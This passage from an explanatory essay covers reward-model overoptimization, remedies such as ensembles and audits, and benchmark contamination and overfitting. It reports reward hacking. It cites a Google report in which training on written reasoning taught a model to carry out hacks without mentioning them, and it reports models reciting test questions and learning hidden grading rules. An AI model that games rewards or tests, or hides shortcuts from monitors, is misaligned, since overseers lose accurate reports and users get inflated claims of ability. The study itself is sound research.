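The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any other answer, so the expected reward of every other answer is the average. The best the developer can do is pick the best relevant answer among those 2M. The expected maximum of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of 2M. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would cap the gain at 3.8σ, and 500 times as many (300,000) would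 cap it at 5.2σ, which is 37% higher.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this upper bound. With roughly M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, rank them all, and choose the highest-ranked relevant one. The resulting gain is within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and pM are large. With noisy labels, ranking answers by their share of wins works nearly as well once there are enough comparisons.

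In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and built 300 pairs of answers for each. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers apiece, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any value of n.

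For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks across ten sizes of data set, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three proxies, the fits with noise-free labels were between 97% and 99%. The results were much the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives high-scoring answers more weight and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

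These fits are stronger evidence for slow, logarithmic growth than for the square root of log M specifically. With the smallest proxy, plain log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, which was statistically indistinguishable from the square-root fit, but it did slightly and significantly worse with the two larger proxies. The gold rewards also departed from the normal distribution that the theory assumes, with a longer tail of bad answers in all four prompts examined.

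They advise letting K grow with log M. Allowing less divergence gives up possible gains, and allowing more risks overoptimization. This rule does not give an exact setting, because the theoretical limit is log(pM) and nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is 12.6 nats, while the largest search in the experiment reached only 8.0. The reported fits also concern the height of the peak and do not test whether the best K follows log M.

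The theory better explains why gains level off than why they turn into losses. Its proofs use a proxy that is the best possible estimate of each answer's gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected gold reward. This proxy gives an average score to any answer that the data do not cover, whereas a real reward model extrapolates to those answers and may give some of them very high scores, which is the extremal failure that Gao and colleagues suspect.

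More data can reduce random labelling mistakes, which average out as comparisons accumulate. When the researchers drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of them, the gain still followed √log M, with fits of 95% to 96%. More data does not remove mistakes that the labeller makes consistently. Neither experiment could detect such mistakes, because each defined the goal as whatever the gold model scores highly. In the riddle above, further labels from the gold model would only have taught the proxy to score the pothole above the sponge. People also make consistent mistakes. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with language models trained against the proxies, to future work.

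### Direct training, ensembles and audits

The same problem occurs without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, developers train the language model directly on the comparisons. The training still implicitly defines a reward, which is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its original one. In 2024, as Aouad and colleagues note, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall with direct methods.

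Most proposed remedies lower the proxy reward where it is uncertain, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls pessimism. Developers usually train several reward models and lower an answer's reward when the models disagree. The paper reports that such methods help in practice, but that researchers have had little principled guidance on which to use or how to set them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the idea to training directly on preferences by using the lowest reward that any model in the ensemble implies.

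Pessimism works only if the models give different scores to the answers that exploit them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that ensembles are harder to exploit when their members differ in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, than when they differ only in the later stage. Even the more varied ensembles could be exploited, because all their members shared some flaws. If those flaws come from the labels, adding members trained on the same labels is unlikely to help.

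A single better-designed reward model can also help. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared a standard Bradley–Terry reward model with two alternatives on 1,000 prompts, using best-of-n with up to 405 answers per prompt. Of the three, the standard model produced the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold rewards. A Bayesian version of it produced the highest gold rewards.

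*Rent-Seeking Language Models* borrows the idea of an audit from economics. During training, developers check some answers against the gold reward and penalize the language model for proxy reward that the gold reward does not support. The paper concludes that frequent audits curb the problem. Outside an experiment, however, the auditor would have to be a person or another imperfect model.

### Training on written reasoning

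A reward can also cause problems when developers apply it to the wrong part of a model's output. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of reward hacking (shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task). If training also scores the reasoning, the model may learn to hide those signs.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes such a case. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that was "not part of any production model". Over the course of training, features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking became 26% more common, even though terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from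 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

This is a causal failure in Garrabrant's sense, because training changed the visible sign of a shortcut without removing the shortcut. More training of the same kind would presumably have strengthened the effect. Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end of training as at the beginning, which suggests that the first model stopped mentioning them because its reasoning affected its score.

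## Overfitting to benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers use the scores to compare versions of a model, choose training methods and advertise the result. Their goal is good performance on the tasks users will bring, and the score is a proxy for it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes critics' charge that researchers overfit to benchmarks over time. Critics use "overfit" for three different problems.

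Adaptive overfitting occurs when earlier scores on a test set guide later choices. If a developer scores many versions of a model and keeps the best one, that version's score is partly due to luck. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers, so the model can recall answers it is supposed to work out. Training for the test task means training a model on the kind of task in a benchmark, but not on the benchmark's actual questions. For example, a developer might add thousands of school mathematics problems to the training data because a popular benchmark consists of such problems.

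A test set of new questions, similar in kind and difficulty to the original ones, would reveal adaptive overfitting and contamination, because lucky or memorized answers to the original questions do not help with new ones. It would not reveal training for the test task, because practice on one type of question also helps with new questions of that type.

### Recent comparisons with altered and hidden tests

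*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two AI models on 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and on altered versions of the same tasks. Lo and Lo made the altered versions by changing the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updating the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 62.5% at the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. General programming skill should help with both versions, so the drop suggests that the models were familiar with these specific tasks. But the changes may also have made the tasks harder, and the comparison doesn't show by how much.

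Kimi-K3.1-Pro also appears to have learned some of the rules in hidden tests. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the researchers looked for grading rules in a model's output that were neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read during the task. An automatic judge found such rules in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and in 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a separate probe, when asked to list its instructions for a task about harmonizing a melody in the style of Bach, the model gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is weak evidence by itself, since music textbooks give similar ranges. Schaeffer and Räuker found stronger evidence in an earlier audit. When they edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model kept following the old rule.

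Overfitting can also occur within a single task. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), AI agents write programs that solve engineering problems, such as simulating fluid flow. The agents work with some public cases, and the benchmark then runs their programs on held-out cases. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 52.2 points on the public cases and 42.0 on the held-out ones. On 22 tasks, its programs got full marks on every public case but averaged 67.0 on the held-out cases. Part of this gap may exist because the held-out cases are harder, since the two sets differ in their physical inputs and coverage.

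### Contamination

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found the most direct evidence of contamination in base models, which have been trained on large amounts of text but not yet adapted for users. The researchers gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let each model continue writing after its answer. Some reproduced other questions from the same test. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced nearly all of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, including a misspelling of "example".

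| Base model | Share of HumanEval recited | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last in the final column, which counts recited questions as wrong. This adjustment is too harsh, because a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7% because it recited 158 questions, although it solved all six of the others. The reported figures imply that it correctly answered about 97% of the unrecited questions on OpenBookQA, a science test, and about 86% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 98.6% and 91.2% overall. Either recall added little to these scores, or the model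 had also seen the questions that it failed to recite. Testing it on new questions would help to show which explanation is right.

Contamination was one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects that it had released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about every task. Versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks.

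The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of the flawed tasks had tests that required details or functions missing from the description. If all 82 are impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it can score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Contamination can supply the missing details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not.

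*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues against trusting any leaderboard that lacks an audit trail. The audit trail would include leakage checks, a list of the hidden requirements that the tests assume, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

Developers cannot easily keep test questions out of training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) notes that questions can enter through copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts, teaching materials, and data sets for teaching models to follow instructions. Some developers also include test questions deliberately. A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations, so the developers of one small model searched for similar meanings as well as matching text (*IronLLM*, 2026). On most benchmarks, removing the overlapping questions changed the model's score by less than 2.5 points.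 This result deserves some caution because the developers checked their own model, but the table above also shows that contamination varies greatly between models.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 newly commissioned problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower than on GSM8K, and several families of models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized it. Many of the strongest models showed little or no drop.

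### Selection from noise

Adaptive overfitting needs no leak, only repeated use of the same test. Suppose 100 models would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and each takes the same 500-question test. The standard error of a score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205,

or about 2 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors above the truth. The best model will therefore score about 75%, which is 5 points too high. On a new test, it would be expected to score 70% again. This is the same mechanism as in Freedman's experiment, with models in place of predictors.

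The inflation is smaller when models make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the correlation between any two models' results across questions, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each score then contains a chance error that all the models share and another of its own. The shared error does not affect which model comes first, so the expected inflation from selection is

5.1 × √(1 − ρ) percentage points.

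With ρ = 0.75, this is about 2.6 points. On about 10% of questions, one such model would be right and the other wrong, compared with 42% if their errors were independent. If all the models gave the same answers, choosing between them would add nothing to the score. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are very similar in this way, which lets test sets be reused more before models overfit to them. Higher accuracy also helps because it lowers the standard error, which in the example above would be only about 1 point at 95% accuracy.

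Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, has allowed some companies to select models in this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the highest score by about 50 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. This increase would be pure inflation if the variants were equally good, but if they differed, private testing would also help a company find a better one.

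Feedback from the test makes selection more powerful. If a participant submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the best set will score about 56% by luck. But the participant can also reverse every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then use the majority answer from all 100 sets for each question. The combined answers would score about 64%. On new questions without feedback, the same method would score 50%.

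Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Moritz Hardt and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger of overfitting to a holdout set with an experiment similar to Freedman's but larger. They generated random labels and 10,000 random variables, then built a classifier from variables whose correlations with the labels had the same sign in the training data and the holdout set. With 500 variables, the classifier scored about 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

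Their remedy is the reusable holdout, a procedure that gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout data. For each model, it compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the holdout data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold. These precautions limit how much the answers can depend on any one holdout example, so the analyst cannot easily fit chance patterns in the holdout set. The procedure can answer a very large number of questions, but only a limited number for which the scores differ by more than the threshold. In the experiment with random labels, it kept the reported accuracy close to 50%.

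Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) designed a simpler method for competitions, called the Ladder. The leaderboard gives a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. In the example with random answers, suppose the previous best is 50% and the margin is 5 points. Only about one random submission in 80 would beat the previous best by that much. The participant would learn very little from the other submissions and could no longer combine them effectively.

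Blum and Hardt prove that, with k submissions and n test questions, the error in the best reported score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even a large increase in submissions adds little to the possible error. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 100 submissions and 500 questions, the expression is about 0.28, or 28 percentage points before any constant factor. Both methods also require the test data to stay private. They can't limit how often a developer consults a public benchmark, and they don't address contamination.

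### Evidence from image classifiers and competitions

Adaptive overfitting has been smaller in practice than these examples might suggest. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) studied more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little of it in most of them. During a competition, participants see their scores on one part of the test data and can submit again. The final ranking uses their scores on another part, which they do not see until the end. The two parts usually come from the same source, so a final score lower than the earlier one is fairly good evidence of adaptive overfitting.

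Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Gains on the old test sets also came with larger gains on the new ones. Adaptive overfitting should produce the opposite pattern, because more of the later models' apparent progress would come from luck. The results are even harder to reconcile with the strong version of Goodhart's law, since performance on new images improved over years of competition for higher scores.

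Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the ImageNet drop to noise in the selection of those images. Recht's team had asked several people whether each image matched its label and used their answers to choose images comparable to the original ones. With so few answers per image, some images seemed to match their labels better than they did, and the new test set included too many of them. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

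In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt considers model rankings, more than the scores themselves, the main scientific product of benchmarks. The ImageNet results support this view. Rankings still hold when every model's score is too high by a similar amount, but they become misleading when one developer has trained on the test questions or privately tested many more variants than its competitors.

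### Training for the test task

A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows how different this problem is from contamination. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorize 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o mini scored 84.5%. On 100 fresh questions, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%. With so few questions, this 7-point difference could be due to chance, but the small model had clearly lost its 15.5-point lead.

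Before this training, the small model scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. Training widened the gap from about 10 points to 26, and the researchers attribute the additional 16 points to memorization. But the model's score on the fresh questions also rose by 21 points, so it learned something from the public questions that carried over, perhaps science, or perhaps just how to answer questions in this format. Fresh questions can reveal memorization, but a higher score on them would look like greater ability in either case.

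The 21-point gain is a real improvement if users want answers to school science questions. But if the benchmark is a proxy for broader ability, practice on its format can make one model look generally better than another that has simply had less practice.

Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task, and they do not consider it malpractice. They propose giving all the models under comparison the same additional training on relevant tasks before testing them. After this extra training, newer language models largely lost their advantage over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. This suggests that much of the apparent progress at a given amount of computation came from more practice on the kinds of task being tested. However, the adjustment shows which model learns more from equal preparation, and users may care more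 about which model works better as released.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers the same problem across many benchmarks. Models that score well on one tend to score well on others, which could mean that they share a general ability or that developers have trained them for every popular type of task. The essay finds some evidence for the latter in Anthropic's Claude models, which were excellent at programming, where Anthropic had concentrated its efforts, but not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Claude later improved at mathematics, and in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used it to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The proof does not show whether the improvement came from general progress or targeted training.

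### Reliability and real gains

A high score can also mislead without overfitting. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a task.

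Arithmetic alone can produce such a gap. A model that answers correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The single-try score accurately measures average performance but is a poor proxy for reliability, and adding test questions would only make the estimate of the average more precise. The gap is therefore not in itself evidence of overfitting. Contamination is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers wrote new starting prompts for the benchmark.

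The way they chose prompts adds a selection effect in the other direction. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five existing models failed it at least once in four tries. Some of those failures were presumably bad luck, but the prompts also concentrate on known weaknesses, so the scores don't measure the models' success rate on easy tasks in general.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of six physics benchmarks, which found wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all of them. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems on every benchmark with four attempts at each. Its scores had been too low because the benchmarks often marked correct solutions as wrong.

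Real improvements in capability also raise benchmark scores, so a rapid rise is not by itself a sign of overfitting. A model that has improved at programming should do better on programming tests, including those its developer has used many times. Kelly and colleagues cite Alpöge's proof and AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics as examples of recent gains. Nobody had the answers beforehand, so neither result can have come from a leak. Both are evidence of real mathematical ability, but they cannot show how much of any particular benchmark score is genuine.
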